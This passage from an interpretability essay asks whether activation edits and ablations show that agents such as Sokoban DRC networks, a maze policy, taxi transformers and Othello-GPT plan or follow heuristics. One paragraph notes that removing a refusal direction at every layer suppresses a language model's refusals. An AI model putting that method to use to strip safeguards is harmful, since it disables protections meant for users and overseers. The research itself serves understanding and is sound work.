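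The trend comes from one templated task, but it shows that researchers cannot assume the amount of self-repair found in one model will hold in another.

### Two ways to overstate planning

Researchers often use ablation to rule out a rival explanation. Suppose an agent goes left when its score for left is above zero. One rule responds to the nearest box and adds 2.0 to the score, and a second responds to a nearby wall and adds 0.5. When a researcher ablates the first rule, the second rule's contribution rises to 1.9, and the agent still goes left. The second rule is also a heuristic, so the result doesn't show that the agent is planning rather than relying on heuristics.

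The second error is to attribute any small ablation effect to self-repair. Suppose a researcher ablates the channels that seem to hold a Sokoban agent's path, and the agent's route barely changes. This suggests that the route doesn't depend on those channels. A researcher who favours planning can answer that other components restored the plan, which may be true. But if researchers treat a large effect as evidence of a plan and attribute a small one to self-repair, no result can count against the claim that the agent plans.

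Even when self-repair is common, a small ablation effect is evidence that the network does not use the component. Suppose ablation leaves behaviour almost unchanged for 30% of the components that a network uses, because of self-repair, and for 90% of those it does not use. A small effect then multiplies the odds that the network uses the component by $0.3/0.9$, or one third. If the odds were even before, the probability falls from 50% to 25%. Self-repair weakens this evidence, but the result would be uninformative only if ablation left behaviour almost unchanged equally often for used and unused components.

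Compensation is an especially tempting excuse for a weak removal effect when steering has already worked. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) distinguishes control, which steering tests, from use, which removal tests. It acknowledges that its own weak removal effects could understate how much the model uses the feature if other components compensated.

Erasure alone cannot explain why steering succeeds where ablation fails. If a later component cancels 70% of any change in A, removing A's contribution of 2.0 lowers the logit by 0.6, and adding 2.0 raises it by 0.6. But a researcher can add 20 and raise the logit by 6, while ablation can remove only the 2.0 that is present. A strong edit may also exceed what later components can cancel, because the responses that Ahmad and colleagues measured levelled off at extreme doses. A fair comparison therefore uses a steering vector no larger than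 the contribution that ablation removes. If steering still has the larger effect, possible reasons include a backup that responds only to a missing signal and a dormant pathway.

Where researchers edit the model can also explain why adding a direction works but removing it doesn't. Earlier work found that adding a refusal direction at one token made a model refuse, while removing it at that token had little effect. Removing it at every layer and position suppressed refusal. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) likewise removed a direction at all 80 layers of a model, because later layers could otherwise write it back. The behaviour under study fell from 21 to 9 of 50 responses in one test and from 23 to 5 in another. Removing a random direction changed the text but preserved the behaviour. A failed ablation at one layer would have been a poor reason to reject this direction, but researchers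 can test whether later layers are restoring a direction by removing it at every layer, instead of assuming that they are.

### What would make the excuse legitimate

The most direct evidence of self-repair is measured compensation by later components. Researchers can report both the direct and total effects of an ablation and identify the later components that account for the difference. They can then repeat the ablation while holding those components at their normal outputs, as Gupta and colleagues did. If self-repair hid the ablated component's effect, that effect should now appear. Holding components that barely responded to the ablation should make little difference.

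Joint ablation gives a second test. In the backup network from the first example, removing A alone costs 0.6, removing B alone costs 0.5, and removing both costs 2.5. The excess over the two separate losses is

$$2.5 - 0.6 - 0.5 = 1.4,$$

which is exactly the compensation. The eraser network gives the same excess, but removing B alone raises the logit by 1.4 instead of lowering it by 0.5. The single ablation of B therefore shows whether it is a backup or an eraser.

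Researchers have to find the backups first, and ordinary ablation is bad at this. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 Small by importance, first in the intact model and then after removing the name movers. Removing them raised the ranking's score for separating the eight known backups from other heads from 0.60 to 0.94, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Joint ablation also needs a control, because removing enough components will damage any network. The control should remove the same number of comparable components that are not suspected backups. It should also disturb the network by the same amount. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) did this in a vision model and found that compensation depended on what the removed blocks had computed, not only on the size of the change.

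This evidence is hard to apply to planning because most of it concerns components that write directly to the output, whereas a plan would mainly work through later components. Its direct effect on the current move could be close to zero, and comparing that with a small total effect would not reveal any compensation. There is also no good reason to assume that intermediate components are repaired as often as late ones. Rushing and Nanda report, though only anecdotally, that heads with some basic intermediate functions do not seem to be repaired.

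Researchers would therefore have to check whether the network restores the plan itself after an ablation. After ablating a Sokoban agent's supposed route, they could look for the route in later activations and test whether removing it there too changes the moves. A complete test would repeat the ablation on each of the agent's passes through its layers.

They would also have to show that another plan, not a heuristic, replaced the missing one. On many boards both lead to the same move, so unchanged behaviour cannot distinguish them, but the corridor level described earlier can. If the agent starts blocking the corridor after the ablation, a heuristic has taken over. If it still keeps the corridor clear, the backup may contain a plan or a better heuristic.

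Researchers do not always find a backup when they search for one. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit it had found for distinguishing living from non-living things, then ran the same search on what remained. It found no strong, compact backup in any of the four models. The models could still have a backup that is spread thinly over many connections, or one that only a different dataset would reveal. But a researcher who attributes a failed ablation to such a backup still needs evidence that it exists.

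## Why a heuristic system also responds coherently to an edited feature

Suppose an edit avoids every problem described so far. The edited state is one the network often reaches, the effect has its natural size and runs through the normal pathway, and no other component compensates. The edit then shows that later computation reads the edited feature, but it doesn't show what that computation does with the feature, because a simple rule can read it just as well as a search can.

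### Two agents and one flag

Two hypothetical agents move one square at a time on a grid. Each has an internal flag that marks its target square. The first agent, the follower, takes the step that most reduces its straight-line distance to the target, and stays put if no step reduces it. The second, the searcher, compares the possible routes to the target on the map and takes the first step of the shortest one.

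On an open board, a researcher moves the internal flag from a square on the left to a square on the right. Both agents turn round and walk to the new square. By Bayes' rule, the odds between the two explanations after this success are

$$\frac{P(\text{search} \mid \text{success})}{P(\text{follow} \mid \text{success})} = \frac{P(\text{search})}{P(\text{follow})} \times \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{search})}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{follow})}.$$

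The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If the edit works 90% of the time on either agent, the ratio is $0.9/0.9 = 1$, so the odds don't change, even after a hundred successes ($1^{100} = 1$).

A wall changes this. In the board below, A is the agent, L the old target, R the new one and # a wall.

```
.  .  .  .  .
L  .  A  #  R
.  .  .  #  .
```

After the edit, the searcher goes up, right twice and down. The follower stays where it is, because the wall blocks the step to the right and every other step takes it farther from R. Suppose that on boards like this, the searcher reaches the new target after 90% of edits and the follower, which occasionally moves at random, after 10%. One success then multiplies the odds of search by 9, so a researcher who started at 1 to 4 (20%) ends at 9 to 4 (69%). From the same starting odds, one failure divides them by 9 and lowers the probability to about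 3%.

The wall provides this evidence, and the edit adds little to it, because moving the visible target on the same board would also have produced a ratio of about 9. The edit separately shows that the agent keeps its target in the flag.

### A stored table that passes the detour test

A third agent has a table for every layout it encountered in training, listing the number of steps from each square to each possible target. The agent reads the flag, looks up the distances from the neighbouring squares and moves to the one with the smallest number. On the board above, the table gives 3 for the square above the agent and 5 for the squares to its left and below it, so the agent goes up. This agent finds the shortest way round the wall wherever the researcher moves the flag. But it only looks up the results of earlier calculations, like the program with one stored route per board.

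To expose an agent that relies on stored tables, the researcher needs a layout that was absent from training. If the gap in the wall moves from the top to the bottom, for example, an agent that searches will go down, but one that falls back on its most similar table will still go up.

| Success rate of the edit | Searcher | Follower | Distance table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open board | 90% | 90% | 90% |
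| Detour, familiar layout | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Detour, new layout | 90% | 10% | 10% |

The table agent also weakens the earlier result. The factor of 9 compared search with one particular heuristic, but the claim that the agent plans competes with all of them. The success rate to use for heuristics is an average over the candidates $h_i$, weighted by how likely each one is:

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{heuristic}) = \sum_i P(h_i \mid \text{heuristic})\,P(\text{success} \mid h_i).$$

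If the follower and the table are equally likely, this is $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.5$ for a detour on a familiar layout. One success multiplies the odds by 1.8. A second brings the total factor to 1.98, and further successes cannot raise it above 2, because the table passes this test as often as the searcher does. More generally, if a share $s$ of the probability on heuristics belongs to ones that pass as often as a search would, repeating the test cannot multiply the odds by more than $1/s$.

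Success on a new layout brings the factor back to 9 if the follower and the table are the only heuristic candidates. But a fourth agent could walk towards the flag and, whenever a wall blocks it, follow the wall until it can walk towards the flag again. This agent would get around many unfamiliar walls without comparing routes. To detect it, the researcher would need boards on which following the wall produces a longer route than necessary. Each test rules out the heuristics that fail it, and the remaining odds depend on how plausible the other heuristics are.

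### Redirecting a maze-solving network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes a real network with something like an internal flag. The network has 3.5 million parameters and receives an image of a maze containing a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner.

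About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels with high values at the position of the cheese. They replaced the values in these channels with those from another maze and checked the most likely action at the decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Across 200 mazes, that action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, though not only, through the location of the cheese.

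The researchers then removed the cheese and edited the channels by hand. Setting a single activation out of 32,768 to a large positive value often sent the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze. They measured this with the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step on the direct path to the chosen square. Averaged over all squares of 13-by-13 mazes, the result was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

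These figures are average probabilities for single steps, not success rates for whole paths. If each correct step on a ten-step path has a probability of 0.647, the agent completes the path without a wrong move or a pause 1.3% of the time. At 0.695, it does so 2.6% of the time. The agent can also make a mistake, turn back and still arrive, so its arrival rate is higher, but that rate can't be calculated from these averages.

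Placing real cheese on the chosen square redirected the agent more reliably than any of the edits did. Mini and colleagues show this result as a map of the maze and give no average. They conclude that the network has other circuits that track the cheese. The edits also worked less well for squares far from the path to the top-right corner.

Both the follower and the searcher would respond to such an edit. The walls help separate them, since a path through a maze often turns away from its target and the follower would get stuck. But each of these mazes has exactly one path between any two squares, so the experiment could not show whether the network compares shorter routes with longer ones. A local rule can solve any maze of this type by repeatedly closing dead ends, except the squares of the agent and the target, until none remain. The squares still open form the path. The edits cannot show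 whether the network uses such a rule, a search or something else.

The network's choices are weak evidence that it uses a heuristic. An agent that wants to reach the cheese quickly should consider the number of steps to it and ignore the straight-line distance. Yet the straight-line distance from the decision square helped predict whether the network would go for the cheese, even after Mini and colleagues accounted for the number of steps. Leaving this distance out lowered the accuracy of the prediction only from 82.4% to 81.7%, and the researchers are less sure of its influence than of that of the number of steps.

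A failed goal edit can be equally uninformative. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) patched activations in the language model GPT-OSS-20B as it moved around a grid. The patches, applied one layer at a time, came from a run with a different goal or agent position that called for a different action. The model's action changed in none of 456 runs. If the goal also reaches the decision through other layers or tokens, such a patch would not change the action of either a follower or a searcher, so the likelihood ratio is again 1.

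### A taxi model with a compass

Two transformers trained on taxi rides come closer to the comparison in the example. They are among several that Vafa and colleagues trained in 2024 to predict a Manhattan taxi's next turn from its origin, its destination and its turns so far. Some models learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes with noise, and others from random walks that ended at the destination. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the models' internal workings in *World Modeling in Transformers*.

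Researchers studying a model that navigates a taxi found a "goal compass", a pair of activation directions that encode the bearing from the taxi to its destination. When they set the compass to a new bearing at every move, the taxi travelled on that bearing. They also found an activation direction for nearly every intersection. In a test on 200 scenes, they edited the taxi's encoded position from one intersection next to the goal to another. The model then chose the move that leads to the goal from the new position in 93% of scenes, compared with 8% for edits towards random intersections and none without an edit.

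The compass edit works in all three kinds of model, but a detour test distinguishes them. In this test, the experimenters replace three out of four moves with the legal move to which the model assigns the lowest probability. They stop doing this once the taxi has just enough moves left to reach its goal.

| Training routes | Median error when steering the compass | Detour test passed |
|---|---|---|
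| Shortest | 25.8° | 0.0% |
| Shortest, with noise | 23.2° | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 18.1° | 63.1% |

The last two models have the same architecture and training objective, so neither factor explains the gap between them. A researcher who had only steered the compass would have found that both models follow their goal direction about equally well, and would have missed that one of them almost never recovers from a detour.

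The evidence doesn't show that the other one plans. Beckmann and colleagues trace its moves mainly to two influences. The direction for the current intersection raises the scores of legal moves, and the compass raises the scores of moves towards the goal. When they removed the compass, over 99% of moves were still legal, but the share of rides that reached a goal 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%. An agent that chooses legal moves in roughly the right direction is close to the follower and doesn't need to compare routes. This is often enough to reach the goal because Manhattan has few long walls.

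Failing the detour test does not prove that a model cannot plan, because the model may have lost track of its position. The model trained on noisy shortest routes represents its position poorly. Simple decoding from its activations identifies only 17.1% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy, compared with 99.6% for the random-walk model. Even the random-walk model partly loses track of its position on unusual routes. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the signal for the correct intersection, it passed 71.9% of detour tests.

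A searcher that loses track of its position will also fail. Suppose this lowers its success rate on detours from 90% to 30%, while the follower's stays at 10%. A success now multiplies the odds that the network is a searcher by 3, and a failure multiplies them by $0.7/0.9$, or about 0.78. The researcher therefore needs to know how well the network tracks its position before treating a failed detour as evidence against planning.

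### Othello-GPT: a board built from many small rules

Activation edits also produce coherent responses in a network trained on a task where planning doesn't help. Othello-GPT is an 8-layer transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced in 2022. It was trained on move sequences from Othello, a board game in which a player must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own. Both sides in these games chose legal moves at random, so the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability, and looking further ahead cannot improve it.

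The model is never given a board, but probes can recover one from its activations. Li's team needed non-linear probes for this. Nanda explains in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that linear probes also work if they classify each square as empty, "mine" or "yours" from the viewpoint of the player to move, rather than as black or white. Such probes are over 99% accurate from the end of the fourth layer, according to the summary by Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*.

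Both teams also edited the network's internal representation of the board, and the predicted moves changed to fit the edited position, even though the game's moves had not produced it. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, reports near-perfect results with simple edits along probe directions.

In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) found many small rules, each tied to a few squares, rather than a compact algorithm that keeps track of the game. One neuron in an early layer marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if the opponent has just played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. The rule is wrong whenever one of those discs belongs to the other player, and later layers usually correct the mistake.

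Other neurons compute legal moves from the board. In total, 1,036 patterns of discs can make a move legal. Lin and colleagues found that 75.2% of these patterns belong to a small group, all for the same move, that a single neuron in the middle layers detects almost perfectly. They could not rule out that the network also contains a single short algorithm, but their best guess was that it has only these separate rules.

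Singh and colleagues later automated the search for such rules. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer, a decision tree that makes at most four checks on the board explained over 70% of the variance in the neuron's activation. They then removed the neurons associated with a particular pattern that makes a move legal. For the 48 squares outside the centre, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, and in 0.76% where a different pattern did. The effect was specific to the pattern, as expected, but the move usually kept much of its probability, so the network must have other mechanisms as well.

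The successful edits are consistent with this. They overwrite the model's board representation after the early rules have computed it, so they would have worked equally well if a compact algorithm had computed it instead.

Tests with unusual inputs are more revealing. Vafa and colleagues compared the original model with a version trained on championship games. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) recounts that the championship version could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. Most of its games became invalid when the experimenters replaced even a small share of the moves with other legal ones. We would expect the same failure from the distance table, which works only on familiar layouts. The original model did not have this problem, though Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises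 during the game and reaches 7.1% by move 58.

Even an accurate representation of the board would not amount to a plan. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose a definition of "world model" that requires a network to represent the current state of the world, but deliberately doesn't require it to simulate the results of actions.

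### Where heuristics end and planning begins

One good counterargument is that an edit with coherent effects over many moves rules out simple reflexes. A rule such as "turn left at a wall" doesn't represent a distant target, so no edit to the rule could send the agent to one.

A long route can come from a rule that looks only one step ahead. Mini and colleagues kept their edit in place throughout the walk, and Beckmann and colleagues reset the compass at every move. The follower also makes a long and sensible journey if its flag stays in the new position. The length of the route shows that the target persists, which the experimenter has arranged. Better evidence of planning is a first step that makes sense only because of a later one, such as the searcher's step up to get round the wall. The question of whether the system plans ahead also arises for the Sokoban agent, which Bush and colleagues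 found follows an edited route, and for a language model, which may look up its rhyme only when it needs one.

Researchers can also choose tests that defeat the heuristics they know about. For *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for positions that a strong chess network was unlikely to solve by heuristics alone. They started with 900,000 puzzles and discarded those that a weaker network could solve and those that the strong network got wrong, which left about 22,500. For their patching experiments, they made small changes to each position and kept the changes that greatly affected the strong network's move but hardly affected the weaker network's output.

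This makes the test much harder to pass with the weaker network's heuristics, but the stronger network may have better ones. Success is evidence of look-ahead only to the extent that such heuristics would be unlikely to solve the same puzzles.

A deeper objection is that the contrast between heuristics and algorithms may be false. One commenter on the work of Lin and colleagues points out that a program for checking legal moves also performs a long series of local checks. If a network did all these checks at once, an observer could mistake the algorithm for a set of unrelated rules. The commenter suggests asking whether a short description could generate all the rules. Another commenter doubts that a transformer of this size could solve the task in a more "algorithmic" way.

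The objection is right that small, local rules can together produce something very like planning. Suppose each open square of a grid holds a number. The target always holds 0, and all other squares start at infinity. In every round, each open square other than the target takes a number one higher than the smallest number among its neighbours. After $k$ rounds, every square within $k$ steps of the target has its correct distance. The agent then moves to the neighbour with the smallest number. Each rule uses only the numbers in neighbouring squares, but given enough rounds, the rules together produce the shortest route on any map.

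Whether this counts as planning depends on how strictly one defines it, and I would not base much on the label. Each number is a prediction of how many more steps the agent will need from that square, and the agent compares these predictions before it acts. But it never explicitly represents a whole route, so it doesn't plan under a definition that requires an explicit sequence of future actions.

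This system and the distance table fail under different conditions. A network with only ten rounds fails when the detour is too long, even on a familiar layout, whereas the table fails on new layouts even when the detour is short. A researcher can tell them apart by varying detour length and layout familiarity separately, and moving the internal target on each kind of board. If the edits work on new layouts until the detour reaches a certain length, the network probably computes distances from the current map. If they fail on new layouts at every length, a stored table is the better explanation.

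## Sokoban agents: what route edits show and what the weights add

A standard Sokoban level has four boxes and four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable long before the mistake becomes obvious.

The agent that Bush and colleagues edited is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). Each of its three layers keeps a grid of numbers in memory from one move to the next. A layer updates each square mainly from the numbers on that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. Before each move, the agent makes three passes, called ticks, through all three layers.

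DRC agents behave as if they plan. They solve more levels when they get extra ticks before their first move. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that the agents learn to take extra time by pacing about. But an agent that followed elaborate learned rules could also benefit from extra time, so Bush and colleagues looked for plans inside the agent.

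### Two facts about every square

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would store a plan square by square, and they defined two concepts to test this:

- *Agent approach direction* records whether the agent will step onto a square again and, if so, from which direction it will next arrive.
- *Box push direction* records whether the agent will push a box off the square again and, if so, which way the next one will go.

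Each concept has five classes: the four directions and "never". The labels depend on what the agent later does, so the researchers could assign them only after the episode ended.

They then trained linear probes to predict the classes from the agent's memory. Probes given the activations from a 3-by-3 patch of the last layer had F1 scores of about 0.87 for each direction of agent movement (1 means no errors). Linear probes given only the corresponding patch of the board scored 0.33 to 0.35. For box pushes, the scores were 0.92 to 0.93 from the activations and 0.40 to 0.42 from the board. The agent's memory therefore contains much more information about its future moves than a linear probe can get from the nearby squares.

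### Steering the agent onto the long route

Bush and colleagues designed two types of level for the edits. In "Agent-Shortcut" levels, the agent can walk to the boxes by a short or a long route. In "Box-Shortcut" levels, three boxes already stand next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by a short or a long route. The unedited agent takes the short route in both.

The edit adds the probe's class vectors, described at the start of the report, to the agent's memory. It adds the "never" vector at the squares of the short route at every step of the episode. It also adds a direction vector at the square where the long route begins, until the agent has stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it. The edit succeeds if the agent solves the level by the long route.

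The researchers made 25 levels of each type, then rotated and reflected them to get 200 of each. They repeated the edits with five trained probes and five random ones, whose vectors they scaled to a similar length. The table gives average success rates, with standard deviations across the five probes in brackets.

| Layer edited | Agent route, trained | Agent route, random | Box route, trained | Box route, random |
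|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% (0.5) | 33.7% (32.7) | 56.2% (1.4) | 31.5% (13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1% (1.9) | 29.8% (36.8) | 72.7% (1.1) | 30.9% (25.8) |
| 3 | 98.8% (0.0) | 27.8% (37.9) | 80.6% (2.4) | 4.1% (5.4) |

The trained vectors beat the random average everywhere. But the agent-route levels contain only two routes, so an edit that only stops the agent from taking the short one leaves the long one as the only way to solve the level. Bush and colleagues do not discuss this explanation, but the spread of their random results makes it plausible. Five success rates can't average 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 points unless at least one is above two thirds, so at least one set of random vectors sent the agent down the long route in most levels.

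The strongest contrast in the table between trained and random probes is for box routes in layer 3. The trained probes succeeded in 80.6% of levels on average, while no random probe can have succeeded in more than about 15%. The contrast is strongest here even though the trained probes succeeded less often than they did for agent routes.

Further experiments in an appendix support this reading. When Bush and colleagues left out the "never" vectors and added only direction vectors, success fell in both types of level, but much more for agent routes. They conclude that the agent relies more on avoiding certain squares when choosing its own path than when choosing box routes. Much of the success of the agent-route edits therefore depends on blocking, while the direction vector contributes a good deal by itself in the box-route edits.

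Bush and colleagues also varied the strength of the vectors and added direction vectors to between zero and three squares of the long route. Vectors that were too weak or too strong worked less well. Extra direction vectors helped when the edit was weak but did harm when it was strong. They attribute the harm to pushing the activations off distribution. The benefit at low strength suggests that the direction vectors add something to the blocking.

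A level with three routes would better separate the effect of blocking one route from the effect of marking another. Suppose the routes take 6, 10 and 14 moves, and a researcher blocks the first and marks the start of the third. An agent that only avoids the blocked squares should take the 10-move route, while one that follows the mark should take the 14-move route.

Bush and colleagues also show examples in which, four steps into an edited episode, the probes decode the long route from the agent's memory. The researchers had added a direction vector to only one square of that route, so the agent must have filled in the rest. This is better evidence than the changed moves, but the probes decode future movement, and an agent that has already turned onto the long route will probably represent the rest of it, whatever made it turn.

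### An edit to a later step that changes an earlier one

The most informative edit uses levels like the corridor level described earlier, where pushing the near box onto its target blocks the way to the far box. Bush and colleagues built 200 of these "Cutoff" levels from 25 designs. The agent solves none of them if it has to move immediately, but solves most of them if it first has to stand still for a few steps.

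In one version of the edit, the researchers marked the mouth of the corridor as a square the agent would step onto, without changing the representation of the box. If the agent then pushes the box out of the way, information about a later step has changed an earlier one. This edit was highly successful in layer 2. Another version marked the direction in which the box should go, and in layer 2 it did no better than random vectors. In layer 3, however, the box edit did much better than the corridor edit.

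Blocking can't explain this result, because the edit uses no "never" vectors. General disturbance is also a poor explanation for a pattern that reverses between layers. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent checks for conflicts between its planned path and its planned pushes in layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3.

The result is good evidence that the marks on squares represent the agent's future actions, but weaker evidence about how the agent arrives at those marks. An agent with the rule "never push a box onto a square you have marked for yourself" would respond the same way, even if it had not compared two plans before marking the square.

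### Plans that improve with extra time

Evidence about how the plans arise comes mostly from experiments without edits. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and decoded its plan after each tick. The decoded plans predicted the agent's later behaviour more and more accurately.

Levels with corridors of different lengths show how the agent uses the extra time. The researchers counted how many extra steps it needed to solve at least half of the levels at each length. It needed none for a corridor of 2 squares, two for 10 squares and three for 14. In the longest corridors, the decoded path grew backwards from the far box, and the agent changed its first push once the path reached the entrance.

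As the previous section explained, such a link between distance and time suggests that the system works out its route from the current map rather than looking it up in a stored table. When the researchers added a wall after the first step, the decoded plan ran through it at first and then changed to go round it, which suggests the same thing. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the agent found it in some levels and missed it in others. Both wall tests are reported as a handful of examples, without success rates.

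Bush and colleagues also followed the agent through the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. Versions of the agent whose plans could be decoded more accurately with probes also gained more from extra time. One would expect this if the agent uses these representations to plan, but many abilities improve together early in training, so the correlation is weaker evidence than the corridor result.

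### Path channels

The probes and edits do not show how the network calculates whether to extend or abandon a route. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for this calculation in the weights of another DRC network, trained for 2 billion steps. That network has three layers with 32 channels each, and a channel is a grid with one number per square.

Researchers inspected all 96 channels and classed 59 as path channels. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will move right. Some channels represent moves in roughly the next 10 steps, while long-term channels represent moves in steps 10 to 50. This lets the network store two moves for one square. If one box will cross a square to the right and another will later cross it downwards, a long-term channel holds the second move until the first is over.

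To test whether the network relies on these stored routes, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced a channel's values with those the network would have produced if it had started from an empty memory and seen only the previous image of the board. This removes what the channel built up over several moves but keeps anything it can work out from that single image.

| Channels that lose their memory | Fall in solve rate |
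|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| Random 37 of the path channels | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The second row is a control showing that the path channels don't matter more simply because there are more of them. The test also uses more natural values than setting the channels to zero would. On medium-difficulty levels, then, the network depends heavily on routes it has been building up over time, which counts against the explanation that it works out each move afresh from the board. The remaining successes fit either explanation, since many levels may be easy enough for the network to rebuild its plan in a single step.

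### The edit with the highest score contains the least plan

Taufeeque and colleagues also checked their channel labels with edits. On 10,000 moves from ordinary levels, they edited the activations to try to change the agent's next action. They compared the results with those from edits based on the 2024 probes.

| What the edit changes | What it represents | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled next-action channels | The next move, copied to every square | 99.7% |
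| Grid next-action channels | The next move, on the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement channels | Routes of the boxes | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | Route of the agent | 53.2% |
| Box-movement probe (2024) | Routes of the boxes | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement probe (2024) | Route of the agent | 20.7% |

The highest-scoring channels contain no plan beyond the next move. The network copies the next action into them at the end of its computation, and its final part reads the action from there. They score highest because the test counts a single changed action, and these channels are closest to the output.

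Whether an agent plans or follows rules, some part of its network must select the next move, so a successful edit to that part does not favour either explanation. The low score for the agent-movement channels is equally weak evidence against a plan, because these channels affect the next move only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test also included box-pushing moves.

Bush and colleagues' measure is better in this respect because the agent has to complete a whole route. Their agent-route edits succeeded in 98.8% of cases, while edits with the 2024 agent-movement probe succeeded in 20.7%. These figures don't contradict each other, since they come from different networks, probes and levels. But they show that a success rate means little without a description of what counted as success and how many alternatives the agent had.

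### How the weights extend and prune a route

A convolutional kernel is the small grid of weights a layer uses to compute a square's new value from the old values around it. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the kernels between path channels have three functions.

First, the kernels extend routes. Those that process the image start short pieces of route at boxes and targets, and others lengthen each piece one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a route usually turns only when it can't continue straight. Together, these kernels act as a transition model, because they encode that a push moves a box one square in the direction of the push.

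Second, they prune routes. Walls produce negative values in the path channels, and the kernels that extend a route also carry these values back along it. A route that leads into a wall therefore weakens from its end towards its beginning.

Third, they make directions compete. Short-term channels for different directions suppress one another on the same square, and the strongest one wins.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this changes a decision. A box can go down or right. The route down starts with a signal of 0.6 and has one more open square before a wall, which has a value of −1. The route right starts with a signal of 0.5 and has one more open square before the target, which has a value of 1. In each round, every open square takes its own signal $s_i$ plus half the value of the next square on its route:

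$$v_i \leftarrow s_i + \tfrac12 v_{i+1}.$$

| Round | Down, first square | Down, second square | Right, first square | Right, second square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.35 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

"Down" is ahead at first. By the second round, news of the wall and the target has reached the first squares, and "right" wins.

Now suppose a researcher adds 0.3 to the first square on the right before the first round, raising it to 0.8. The box goes right immediately. The edit would work just as well if the factor of one half were zero, even though the unedited network would then never detect that the route down is blocked and would always choose "down". The edit's success therefore doesn't show whether the network evaluates its routes, because that depends on a weight the edit bypasses. A researcher can find out by reading the weight or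 removing it.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the network's actual mechanisms by intervening on them. In a level with two equally good routes, they removed the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels, and both routes stayed active instead of only one. In another level, they made the negative values at a wall positive. The network then drew its route straight through the wall instead of backing out of the dead end.

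They repeated the second test on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where a square's path value had dropped sharply next to a negative value. Making the negative value positive prevented the drop in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term channels, where competition between directions also produces negative values. The test measured the neighbouring square's activation but not whether the agent then failed the level, so it doesn't show how many levels the agent solves because of pruning.

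Taufeeque and colleagues also used the account of the weights to predict how to repair a failure. The original network can't solve versions of a winding test level larger than 15 by 15 squares. On large boards the path values fade as a route gets longer, so they multiplied the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2. The network then solved versions of the level up to 25 by 25. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, including the outer wall, so it is unlikely to rely on a table of stored routes.

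### What kind of evaluation this is

The path channels store a route explicitly, so they come closer to planning, as Bush and colleagues define it, than the previous section's grid of distances does. The pruning kernels also provide a form of evaluation, because they eliminate a route based on where it leads.

The network normally finds short routes because they connect first, and it does not seem to compare routes by length. Taufeeque and colleagues placed two unfinished routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one because its last squares lay in a straight line and it arrived with a higher value. When they left the long route three squares short instead, the network chose the short one.

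That evaluation is narrower than a chess program's, and descriptions of the work vary accordingly. *Interpreting learned search* calls the path values analogous to a value function, the part of a planning algorithm that rates a plan. The slides for a conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, use the phrase "sort of a value function". The version for the same conference in 2026, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, describes the kernels as part of a learned transition model.

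The pattern for extending routes, which fits the account, is clear when the researchers average many kernels, but most of the individual kernels they plotted for one direction don't show it. However, four more networks trained from different starting points also developed path channels and similar extension kernels, so the pattern is not an accident of one training run.

Much of the network remains unexplained. Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the 96 channels, and they report that these channels sometimes matter, apparently more on difficult levels. The network plans for each box separately, and nobody has explained what makes it switch from one box to another. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can change the network's plan for no apparent reason. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute such changes to unidentified heuristics that may influence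 which of the network's routes survives.

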